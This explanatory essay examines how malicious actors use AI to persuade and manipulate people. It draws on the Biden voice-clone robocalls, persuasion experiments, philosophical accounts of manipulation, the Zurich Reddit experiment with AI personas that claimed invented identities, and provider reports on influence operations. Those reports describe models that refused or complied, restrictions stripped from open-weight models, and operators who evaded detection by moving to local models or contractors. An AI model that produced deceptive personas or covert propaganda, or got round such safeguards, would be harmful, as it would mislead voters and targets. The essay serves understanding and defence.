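# How malicious actors can use AI to influence and manipulate people

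## What it takes to influence an outcome through people

AI-driven influence is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, feel or do. Much of it is ordinary advertising and campaigning. Malicious actors use the same tools to mislead voters, fake public support, cheat people out of money or win over an employee who has access to something valuable. The voter casts the vote and the account holder sends the money, so these actors don't need to break into a voting machine or a bank's computers.

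In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters there received phone calls in which a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, an American political consultant, had written the script and paid an acquaintance $150 to have software speak it in an imitation of Biden's voice. A calling company placed 9,581 of these calls in one evening, according to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) in which the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, fined Kramer $6 million.

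Biden won anyway, as a write-in candidate. Kramer told a state court that he had meant the calls as a warning about AI, and the jury acquitted him of every charge, as Ramer reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). According to the League of Women Voters, a voting-rights group and one of the plaintiffs in a separate civil suit, Kramer never answered that suit, and a federal court ruled against him and barred him from sending deceptive AI calls again. He is therefore an imperfect example of a malicious actor, but anyone who wanted to change the result of a vote and could do so only by influencing voters would have faced the same tasks.

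### From a message to an outcome

Kramer could not cast anyone's vote, so he had to produce a message, get it to people, hold their attention, change something they believed or felt, and get enough of them to act on it to change the result. The attempt fails if any of these steps fails, and people drop out at each one.

Scholars have described such chains for decades. The social psychologist William McGuire counted twelve steps in processing a persuasive message, beginning with exposure, according to The Communication Initiative, a development communication network. The political scientist John Zaller used two steps, in which a voter receives a message and then accepts it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses Zaller's version and shows how many people can drop out along the way. The researchers bought advertisements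 on Meta's social networks that offered people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. The advertisement reached 8,253 users and produced 73 conversations in which the user said at least two things. In the team's survey experiments, support for a policy was still about 5 percentage points higher a month after a persuasive conversation. If the Meta conversations worked equally well, they gained three or four supporters for the policy.

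AI makes messages almost free to produce. Chen and colleagues paid around five cents in computing for each conversation. Conversations are especially expensive to produce by hand because a person has to spend time on every reply.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the research for governments, points out that getting content in front of people often costs more than making it. Kramer's recording was easy to make, but he also needed a list of likely Democratic voters, a company to dial them, and a caller ID that would get them to answer. He told FCC investigators that he chose a local Democratic organiser's number because people in New Hampshire are more likely to answer a call from New Hampshire.

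AI can help campaigns reach more people when they are limited by staff. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, a growing number of campaigns used chatbots to text voters. These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Some people in the industry regard political texts as a limited and annoying tool that AI will not improve, as NPR reported in *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026).

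A chatbot that answers people may hold their attention better than a recording. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues paid nearly 77,000 UK adults to take part in experiments in which AI models argued politics with them. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The conversations also shifted opinions, on average. However, these participants had signed up for a survey, and people who receive an unexpected message may be less willing to engage.

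Changing people's opinions is not always enough to make them act. People do not always do what they intend, and *Theory*, a National Academies Press chapter on health campaigns, lists missing skills and practical obstacles among the reasons. Getting people to act may also require different methods from convincing them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge people to sign real petitions, and the approaches that shifted opinion most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Kramer's message avoided much of this difficulty. It did not have to change anyone's view of Biden, only to convince his supporters to skip Tuesday's vote, and staying at home takes very little effort.

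AI can make each conversation cheaper, but it doesn't change how many people a campaign must influence to change an outcome. To reverse a 50,000-vote margin, a campaign needs just over 25,000 people to switch sides, or just over 50,000 of the winner's voters to stay at home. Opponents are also talking to the same voters, and Bengio and colleagues list competing viewpoints as one reason manipulation may be harder in the real world than in the laboratory.

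### The human methods

People did all of this before AI, and any claim about what AI adds is a comparison with them.

A campaign can pay a broadcaster or website to show the same 30- or 60-second advertisement to a whole audience, but viewers can't reply to it. Google's figures put the price of an unskippable YouTube advertisement at $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand showings, but campaign professionals told Chen and colleagues that the real price in the 2024 election season was about $50, or five cents a showing. The computing for an AI conversation costs the same, but the advertiser's five cents also covers reaching the viewer. Advertisers can reach an enormous number of viewers, though the effect on each is usually tiny.

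Canvassers talk with voters at the door or by phone, so they can listen and respond. Researchers often find long conversations of this kind especially persuasive. When Chen and colleagues wrote instructions for their chatbot, they drew on training material from earlier experiments with human persuaders: using plain words, showing understanding, acknowledging feelings and answering objections. Canvassing is limited by labour, because a volunteer can hold only one conversation at a time and many people don't open the door.

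A troll farm is an office where people are paid to run fake social media accounts. Each employee plays several invented characters, who post, argue and repeat one another's claims so that readers mistake them for many unconnected people. Staff at the best-known troll farm, the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, posed as Americans around the 2016 US election. A troll farm is one way to run an influence operation, which is a coordinated effort to shape opinions or decisions while hiding who is behind it or why. Wages limit how large a troll farm can be, and its staff have to pass for locals in a language that may not be their own.

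A confidence trick usually works on one victim at a time. A swindler poses as a lover, an official or a business partner, earns the victim's trust over days or months, and then asks for money or a secret. This is manipulation, which means influence that works by misleading a person or exploiting a weakness in their judgment. The swindler needs the same chain as the campaigner but far fewer successes, since one large payment can cover hundreds of failed approaches. Poor reach therefore hurts a swindler less than it hurts a campaign. More of the swindler's expense comes from hours of patient conversation, which a chatbot can provide for little money.

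### Language models and who controls them

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned to write and converse from vast amounts of text. Unlike the software behind the fake Biden call, which could only read out a script, a language model could have answered the voter's questions.

Developers build these models in stages. During pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights. Developers then shape how the model behaves through further training, called post-training. They may show it examples of good answers or reward it for answers that people prefer.

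An operator can also post-train a model to persuade. In one method that Hackenburg and colleagues tried in conversation experiments, the model drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, a second model predicted how much each would persuade the listener, and the listener saw only the one with the highest prediction. An operator who cannot train a model can still steer it with a prompt, which is written instructions that the model receives before or during the conversation.

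A manipulator can use either a hosted model or an open-weight one. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and customers use it through an account, so the provider can see what they are doing and cut them off. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files, then run and alter the model without the developer seeing how they use it. Some of these models are small enough to run on a laptop. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily, as Bengio and colleagues note.

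### How to read a persuasion experiment

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from randomised experiments. In an invented example, researchers ask 2,000 residents of a town to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agree that the high street should close to cars. They then randomly assign 1,000 residents to a treatment group, which chats with a language model instructed to argue for closure, and the other 1,000 to a control group, which chats with the same model about cooking. Both groups average 50 before the chats. Afterwards, the treatment group averages 58 and the control group 51.

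Persuasive effect = 58 − 51 = 7 points on the 0–100 scale.

The effect is 7 points rather than 8, because the control group rose by a point without hearing any argument. Perhaps something in the news caused that rise, or answering the same question twice made people think. Random assignment makes the subtraction fair, because two groups of this size should be much alike in age, politics and stubbornness, leaving the topic of the conversation as the only systematic difference between them.

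The seven-point shift is an average, so everyone may have warmed to the idea a little, or a tenth of the group may have moved 70 points and the rest not at all. It is also an estimate. If the answers have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) of 30 points, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, is 4.4 to 9.6 points.

Researchers can also measure an effect by the share of people who hold a view. If 46% of the treatment group favours closure and 40% of the control group does, the effect is 6 percentage points, or 60 extra supporters per thousand people. The term can be confusing because Hackenburg and colleagues use "percentage points" for movement along the 0–100 agreement scale, while in their petition study an effect on signing in percentage points refers to the share of people who signed. The conversation experiments found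 that post-training could raise persuasiveness by as much as 51%. That figure is a relative increase, so it does not mean that half the audience changed its mind. In the invented town, a gain of that size would raise the effect from 7 points to about 10.6.

Researchers also need to measure changes in people's opinions rather than their impressions of the message. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for assessing o1, a model from 2024, mainly by how persuasive raters thought its messages were, because such ratings rarely track the messages' effect on people's views. To learn whether an effect lasts, researchers have to ask participants again later. Chen and colleagues did so after five weeks, when 3,412 of the 5,198 participants in their first experiment responded.

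The town experiment tests whether AI can persuade people, but not whether it beats the human baseline, meaning what a human persuader, advertisement or fraudster achieves at the same task. To test that, the researchers would need another group, perhaps 1,000 residents who talk to a campaigner about the high street. If those residents' views also shift by 7 points, the AI is only as persuasive as a person, though it may well be cheaper.

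The experiment gives limited evidence about whether AI changes outcomes, because the researchers supplied the audience. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Nobody knows whether the same reduction applies to chatbots, but if it did, the 7 points in the town would shrink to about 1.

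Suppose, generously, that there is no discount. The campaign for closure gets 2,000 voters to chat, gains its full 6 percentage points, and all 120 new supporters turn out for the referendum. That is enough to win if closure was going to lose by 50 votes, but not if it was going to lose by 900.

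## Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

In the hypothetical referendum, the chatbot might have won over the 120 residents with accurate figures on traffic fumes or with a made-up story about a child run over by a bus. A survey would measure the same effect of 6 percentage points either way, so a persuasive effect alone can't show whether the influence was honest.

Persuasion in the stricter sense means changing someone's belief or choice by offering reasons or information they can weigh. A chatbot that gives residents the council's air-quality readings is persuading them. If it invents the readings, it is deceiving them, because deception means deliberately causing someone to believe something false. It could also deceive them with a true statement, for example by telling them that asthma admissions have doubled since the council widened the road, so that they blame the road,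 while leaving out that admissions rose only because the hospital took over another town's patients.

Coercion works by threat. If someone threatens to smash a shopkeeper's windows unless she backs the closure, the threat works because she understands her situation. Robert Noggle surveys these distinctions in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026). He quotes Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, who say incentives become coercive when they are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them.

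Manipulation includes using deception to steer someone's choice. It also includes exploiting a weakness without false statements or threats, for example by making a bereaved father feel that voting for cars would betray his daughter. The categories overlap. A blackmailer who threatens to publish photographs he doesn't have is both coercing and deceiving his victim.

### Four accounts of manipulation

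Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason excludes most of what people ordinarily call manipulation. The definition would cover a hidden "Drink Coke" message if subliminal advertising worked as people imagine, because the message would change what viewers bought without giving them anything to think about. But someone being guilt-tripped usually thinks about it a great deal. A definition that covers every non-rational influence is too broad, because dressing up for a job interview would then count as manipulation.

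The bypassing account also fits much AI influence poorly. In experiments before several elections, chatbots changed people's preferences by making many factual claims, some of them incorrect, according to heise online's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising*. People who heard a false claim could reason well about it and still reach the wrong answer. The philosopher Massimo Renzo allows for this in his version of the account, in which manipulators use a person's reasoning and interfere with it so that it goes wrong.

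*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) instead treats secrecy as the problem. It defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. This definition suits the internet, where people often can't tell why they are seeing a particular message. However, it leaves out manipulation that happens openly. A teenager's nagging for a new phone may work even though the parent knows exactly what the teenager is doing and why.

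A defender of the hidden-influence account can reply that the parent was either coerced or knowingly gave in to a bad reason, and that neither is manipulation. This keeps the definition consistent, but it excludes nagging, guilt trips and emotional blackmail, which many people would consider prime examples of manipulation.

Noggle's own account, first published in 1996, treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. He holds that beliefs should be true, attention should go to whatever matters for the decision, and emotions should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of these standards. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs and unjustified suspicion and jealousy. This account can explain how someone manipulates without lying, and it is the most useful of the four for thinking about chatbots.

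The view that manipulation works by causing mistakes does not easily explain pressure. A friend who says she will sulk for a month if you vote for a proposed closure may be telling the truth, and it may be reasonable for you to care. In a 2025 book, Noggle replied that giving in to manipulative pressure is also a mistake, because the person acts against their own better judgment. That is true in some cases, but a parent who gives in and buys a child a phone to have a quiet evening may have judged sensibly.

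Other writers explain manipulation in terms of pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. He isn't convinced that he needs it and could say no, but that would be awkward. On this view, manipulation sits between persuasion, which involves no pressure, and coercion, which involves a lot. Misdirection is an obvious counterexample, because a swindler who draws your eye away from the small print hasn't pressured you to do anything. Most of these writers therefore claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

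Joel Rudinow combined the two ideas in 1978, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This is close to the definition used here, but it doesn't explain what deception and playing on a weakness have in common. Shlomo Cohen argues that no set of conditions will capture every case, and that influences resemble the clearest examples of manipulation to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests getting round the dispute by finding the particular feature that makes people complain of manipulation and asking whether it is objectionable.

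### Four test cases

Suppose an out-of-town shopping centre would profit if the high street closed to cars. It secretly pays for a chatbot that advises residents on the referendum about the closure. The chatbot states only true facts, all of them favourable to closure. Residents can weigh these facts, so the chatbot doesn't bypass their reason, and nobody is pressuring them. The hidden-influence account counts this as manipulation. Noggle's account does too, if residents come to believe that the chatbot is impartial or pay too little attention to the facts it omits.

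If the chat window had shown the shopping centre's name at the top, the same one-sided facts would have been much less objectionable, because residents would have known to look for the other side elsewhere, as they do with campaign leaflets. So the main wrong was hiding the sponsor's identity.

Some evidence suggests that exposing this kind of influence weakens it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, asked 488 people to seek advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them used an interface that showed them the model's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people without the interface. But the interface also exposed emotional tactics such as flattery, so the experiment doesn't show how much disclosing only a sponsor's name would reduce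 the influence.

An example of the second case is a bot labelled "AI assistant of the Yes campaign" that tells residents the council has promised free parking nearby, when it hasn't. The label discloses the speaker, sponsor and purpose, so the wrong lies in the false claim about parking.

It is harder to decide whether the campaign is manipulating anyone, because language models sometimes make things up and perhaps nobody at the campaign knew the claim was false. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's account as one in which manipulation depends on what the influencer intends. If the campaign sincerely believed the parking claim, it wasn't manipulating on that account. The philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation more broadly, as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them any good reasons. By that definition, a campaign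 that never checks its bot can be manipulative without deliberately lying, and so can an operator who picks the most persuasive of a dozen drafts and never asks why it persuades. Klenk's version seems better suited to AI, since an operator can now set a goal and leave the choice of tactics to the model.

In the third case, one operator runs a thousand accounts that pose as residents. Each posts a single defensible opinion, such as that the buses are too slow, the pavements are too narrow, or children should be able to cycle to school. A reader could judge any of these comments on its merits, and might agree with all of them. But the number of comments misleads the reader about how many people support closure. Support from a thousand separate people would be decent evidence that closure is popular, and perhaps that it has some merit, but these comments show only what one person wants.

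When someone uses AI to pose as many local residents who share an opinion, hidden identity doesn't fully explain what is wrong. A real resident who posts under a pseudonym also hides who she is, and hardly anyone minds. The example also doesn't fit the view that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, because the reader draws a sensible conclusion from the false premise that the residents are real. Some readers may also feel pressure to agree with what looks like a majority.

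The last case is a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write to a widow every morning, asking how she slept, praising her garden and wishing her luck at the dentist. The messages contain no false factual claims. They are still trickery in Noggle's sense, because they lead her to believe, perhaps after careful thought, that somebody cares about her, and to feel a trust that the situation doesn't justify. The fraudster doesn't need to pressure her until he asks for money.

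If a friend sent the widow the same messages, they would be kind. Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article cites an argument by Sarah Buss that courtship often involves manipulation, much of it harmless or even valuable. The widow's case is so bad because of the sender's purpose, which she would reject at once if she knew it.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

One real case combined these features in a way that people still find hard to judge. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-written comments to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there for others to challenge, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The forum's members learned of the experiment only when its moderators announced it in April 2025.

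Some of the accounts used invented identities. One wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, another "as a Black man" criticising the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third as a worker at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

The researchers described their method in a summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). For each post, language models drafted 16 replies, another model chose one through a knock-out tournament, and an account posted it, typically about 15 minutes later. The team randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the system. The generic version saw only the post. The personalised version also received a model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their last 100 posts and comments. The third version imitated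 comments that had earned deltas.

The generic replies earned deltas 17% of the time, the personalised ones 18% and the imitations 9%, against about 3% for human comments. The large gap between AI and human comments is hard to interpret, because the team randomised posts only among the three AI versions. People chose which posts to comment on, including kinds that the team had screened out because answering them required recent knowledge. The team also discarded more than half of the 1,061 posts it had answered, because they had since disappeared from the forum. A delta is also a public gesture that may not reflect a lasting change of opinion. The invented biographies add a further problem, since a reader may have awarded a delta because the commenter claimed to be a rape survivor, rather than because of his argument.

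According to the summary, users never raised concerns that the comments came from AI. However, Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that 21 of the researchers' original 34 accounts were shadow-banned within two weeks, meaning that other users could no longer see their posts. The other 13 accounts remained active.

The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators had helped with other studies, but they said they would have refused permission for this one if the researchers had asked. One moderator told Retraction Watch that this team was "actively manipulating members of the subreddit rather than simply observing data" (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried about whether people would keep debating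 on the forum if they suspected they were talking to bots.

The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the decision. They argued that people who have agreed to take part in a persuasion experiment don't behave like the targets of a real manipulator, who suspect nothing. They also pointed out that members of this forum ask for arguments against their views, and that a researcher had checked every comment for harm before it went up. Finally, they cited the approval of the university's ethics committee. But the committee had given them non-binding advice to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025).

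The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, though it initially defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025), Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst argues that taking part in a study is a service and that people must know about the risks even when they are small. *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* (Research Live) reports that the team eventually promised not to publish and to stop using the data.

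The hidden identity and the false testimony were wrongs in themselves, and the researchers' good purpose could at most outweigh them. That purpose was much better than a fraudster's, and the researchers were right that a consenting volunteer is a poor stand-in for an unsuspecting target. The bots also argued against whatever the poster believed rather than for one party. But posters had asked for arguments, not for invented witnesses. If someone objects that paying physics teachers more will breed resentment in the staff room, it matters little whether a teacher or a machine wrote the objection. But "I work at a domestic violence shelter, and I've seen firsthand" gives the reader a reason only if somebody works at the shelter and saw something.

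### Judging influence by its results

All of this requires knowing what the speaker was doing. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose a test based on the resulting opinions instead. They want a standard that people can accept without first agreeing on which opinions are correct, partly because European Union law now prohibits some harmful manipulation by AI.

Their standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and let them question competing experts. Then they survey the same people again. The change in average opinion is an estimate of how the public's views would shift if people had the time and information to consider the issues properly. Hewitt and colleagues argue that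 if a chatbot moves people in the same directions, that is a first reason to regard its influence as benign.

Researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting systems, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed a set of the proposals with their model, which had no instructions to persuade them, and the rest talked to it about travel.

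About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, opinions tended to shift as they had in the deliberative polls. A match this close would seldom arise by chance (p = 0.02 for the questions on US politics and 0.01 for those on chatbots). It did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects.

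The results differed on polarisation. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had narrowed by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale in the deliberative polls, but it did not narrow after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which political opponents are less likely to do, but they did not test this explanation.

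A developer can use the test to check whether a popular chatbot is shifting its users' views in strange directions, but it is much less useful for catching a manipulator. Suppose a deliberative poll had found that informed residents came to support closing the high street. The shopping centre's secret chatbot and the Yes campaign's bot, with its lie about parking, would both pass because they push opinion the same way, while an honest campaigner who persuaded people of the opposite view would fail. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model may reach the same result as deliberation by a different route, and that its influence might sometimes be better than deliberation. The test also can't be applied to private decisions that no deliberative poll covers, such as whether a widow should send money to the man who writes to her every morning.

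### What counts as misuse

Misuse therefore has to be defined by the method of influence. From here on, it means using AI to influence people by misleading them about the facts, about who is speaking and why, or about how many people agree; by exploiting a weakness in their judgment; or by threatening them. Carelessness is enough to count as misuse, so an operator is still responsible when the model comes up with the falsehoods. Using a bot that is labelled as one to give people true but one-sided arguments is not misuse under this definition, even if the bot is extremely persuasive and promotes an unpleasant cause.

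Misuse doesn't require malice, which depends on what the operator is trying to achieve. The Zurich team misused AI without malice. Kramer's fake Biden calls were also misuse, even if he meant them as a warning, because they misled voters about who was speaking.

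## What access to AI a manipulator needs

Manipulators could probably still use AI even if developers never released the weights of their models. They would have to use hosted models, whose providers can refuse to help them. But refusals would shut manipulators out only if they needed a model without restrictions, providers could recognise harmful requests and refuse them, and a manipulator who was refused had no adequate alternative. Cases published by AI companies and security researchers cast doubt on all three conditions.

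### What manipulators ask for

Most of the writing in a scam or an influence operation is routine. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers, very likely in Cambodia, who posed as lawyers and offered to recover money people had lost to earlier scams. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from their victims. People campaigning for Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, used ChatGPT to write short news articles and comments to go under them. Other users, probably in China, asked for polite emails offering American officials and policy analysts paid consulting work. OpenAI suspects they were trying to recruit sources for an intelligence service, but acknowledges that some of the requests looked like ordinary recruitment.

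These users didn't need an unrestricted model for any of that. A provider could hardly refuse to translate messages or draft polite emails without also refusing honest customers.

A case from Kenya shows how little a request to an AI may reveal about the user's purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator who had Claude, the company's model, write tweets in batches of exactly 50. Some praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others said that the opposition was falling apart. The operator told Claude to make the tweets look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. That instruction didn't distinguish the political work from advertising, because the operator used the same template, word for word, to promote shops in tweets that also posed as ordinary people's. The operator had decided on the political message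 before using Claude, which mainly supplied volume and natural-sounding wording.

A less restricted model might not have helped such people much anyway. Someone linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, used a single ChatGPT prompt to generate seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. One had over 150,000 views and another had 57. The less successful account lacked an audience. It had 827 followers, while the other had more than 600,000.

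Some requests reveal the manipulator's purpose, and models refuse some of those. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic, who used Claude to produce propaganda for a local radio station, asked it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, but it had helped with much else, including contracts that required the station's staff to be loyal to Russia.

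Models also comply with requests that look just as bad. The fake lawyers used OpenAI's models to make a New York State Bar Association membership card. Anthropic reported that one person in Bangladesh connected Claude to a program named "fake_news_3.py" and produced about 300 false stories and at least 1,500 headlines.

Providers detect manipulation better when they review an account's activity over weeks instead of judging one request. Anthropic can sometimes spot an influence operation while its operators are still choosing targets and writing the material, before any social network could see it. Careless users can also reveal what they are doing. One of the people behind a Cambodian romance scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". But by the time a provider recognises such an account, the operators have usually already used the model for some of their work.

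### The operation against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. She had publicly criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. OpenAI linked the account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement.

The plan had six parts. Operators would post hostile comments about Takaichi and amplify them. They would attack her position on immigration, partly through emails to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents. They would stir up complaints about the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, and encourage anger about American tariffs to draw attention away from relations with China. Finally, they would spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

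ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped asking. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same operation, which had gone ahead, apparently without ChatGPT. The report covered five of the six parts of the plan, omitting Inner Mongolia, and listed hashtags that the operators had launched, including one that meant "right-wing symbiont". According to the report, they had also asked Japanese influencers for support.

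OpenAI's investigators searched for that hashtag and found it on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, from late October onwards. It accompanied memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and about the harm American tariffs were doing to Japanese farmers. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, but they didn't appear to come from OpenAI's models. In November, some accounts posted the same memes under a new version of the hashtag, in more idiomatic Japanese.

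Hardly anyone saw this material. By late November, none of the YouTube videos the investigators found had more than four views. The tweets typically had no likes, replies or shares, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. The investigators probably missed some material, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in its first few days.

The attack on Takaichi was a small part of what the user called "cyber special operations". According to one draft report, 300 operators worked in the user's province alone, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere in China. Together, the teams ran thousands of fake accounts and had a list of more than 100 tactics. The user also described AI models running on the operators' own computers, including the Chinese open-weight language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 and the object-recognition model YOLOv8.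 The teams used AI to monitor and profile people, translate, write posts and handle internal paperwork. OpenAI could not confirm which models they had used.

Even with all these people and machines, the operators struggled to get attention. In one update, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments.

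The operators may have done more damage when they went after individual dissidents. They told ChatGPT that they had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of an activist named Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported such a hoax in 2023. They also claimed to have posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident about his or her public statements. According to the user's reports, some targets posted less or gave up altogether, a harm that view counts would not measure.

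### Refusal and exposure

The refusal didn't stop the operation against Takaichi. Nobody outside it knows whether the staff then used a locally run model for the planning or did the work themselves, but they could probably have managed without AI. The fake obituary spread in August 2023, well over a year before DeepSeek released R1. The same refusal might have been a bigger setback for a lone operator without a computer that could run a good model.

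However, OpenAI learned of the operation only because someone used a hosted model, and the office work they did with it exposed the operators. The hashtag in the status reports led investigators to an X account that had insulted Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li, ten months earlier. The user had also mentioned a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall". Those words were in the logo of a site that OpenAI had already connected to Spamouflage, a Chinese influence operation that Meta attributed to people associated with law enforcement.

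If the user had edited the reports with a local copy of Qwen, OpenAI would have seen none of this. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks that broke its rules, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Published cases like these over-represent people who use hosted models, so they are a poor guide to how many manipulators work entirely on their own machines.

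ChatGPT refused to help in mid-October, but the user could still use it at the end of the month. Investigators would not have seen the status report if the account had been banned immediately, though a ban might have seemed safer. The account's continued access did little for the operation beyond helping with its paperwork.

### Five forms of access

The operators in China could use local models, ChatGPT or 300 staff. Other manipulators have fewer choices, but they need much less than control of a model's weights. Their options range from altering a model themselves to never using one directly.

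**Altering an open-weight model** gives a manipulator the most control. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that had set up more than 300 fake news sites and other websites that year. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, which reportedly helped pay for his AI servers. Recorded Future thinks he uses an altered version of Meta's Llama 3 to fill the sites with rewritten versions of real news articles. The model is small, with about 8 billion weights, and someone has removed its restrictions.

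Dougan complained that Western models were biased. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he said there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news, and that he had asked TASS, a Russian state news agency, for articles to train one on.

Removing a model's restrictions can make it worse at following instructions, and some of CopyCop's articles contained the model's replies to its operator. According to one reply, the model could only rewrite the text using information up to January 2023. A reader who saw this on an American local news site would have had good reason to be suspicious.

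**Using a hosted model through an account** gives the manipulator less control, but the model is more capable and there are no computers to buy or maintain. That may explain why operators with access to free Chinese models still use American ones. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group of accounts, likely from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts opposing data centre construction in the United States.

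**Paying a contractor** means the manipulator doesn't need an account or any skill with AI. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with articles in some 20 languages. Anthropic concluded that the agency's politics changed depending on who was paying. BBS Bilisim, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia and sold access to it. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports on leaked documents suggesting a Chinese company, GoLaxy, was using AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The Cipher Brief's *What Beijing Calls Open, Washington Should Call an Operation* (2026) notes GoLaxy's ties to the Chinese state.

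A contractor also makes its clients harder to identify. Anthropic banned LKM but couldn't confirm who had commissioned its articles, so those clients can still hire another contractor.

**Planting material that other people's AI reads** requires only the ability to publish on the web. The manipulator can't choose what a chatbot says or to whom, so it may not repeat the planted claims, but the method sometimes works. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that Russian actors have got chatbots to cite a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate.

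**Persuading someone who already controls a system** requires no access to AI. Suppose the town voting on its high street has a chatbot on its council's website. Someone from the shopping centre could befriend the employee who writes the chatbot's instructions and persuade him to make it favour closure. The nearest real example in OpenAI's report involves a communications company rather than an AI system. In 2023 the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of a campaign against dissidents that included recruiting a security engineer from at least one Western firm.

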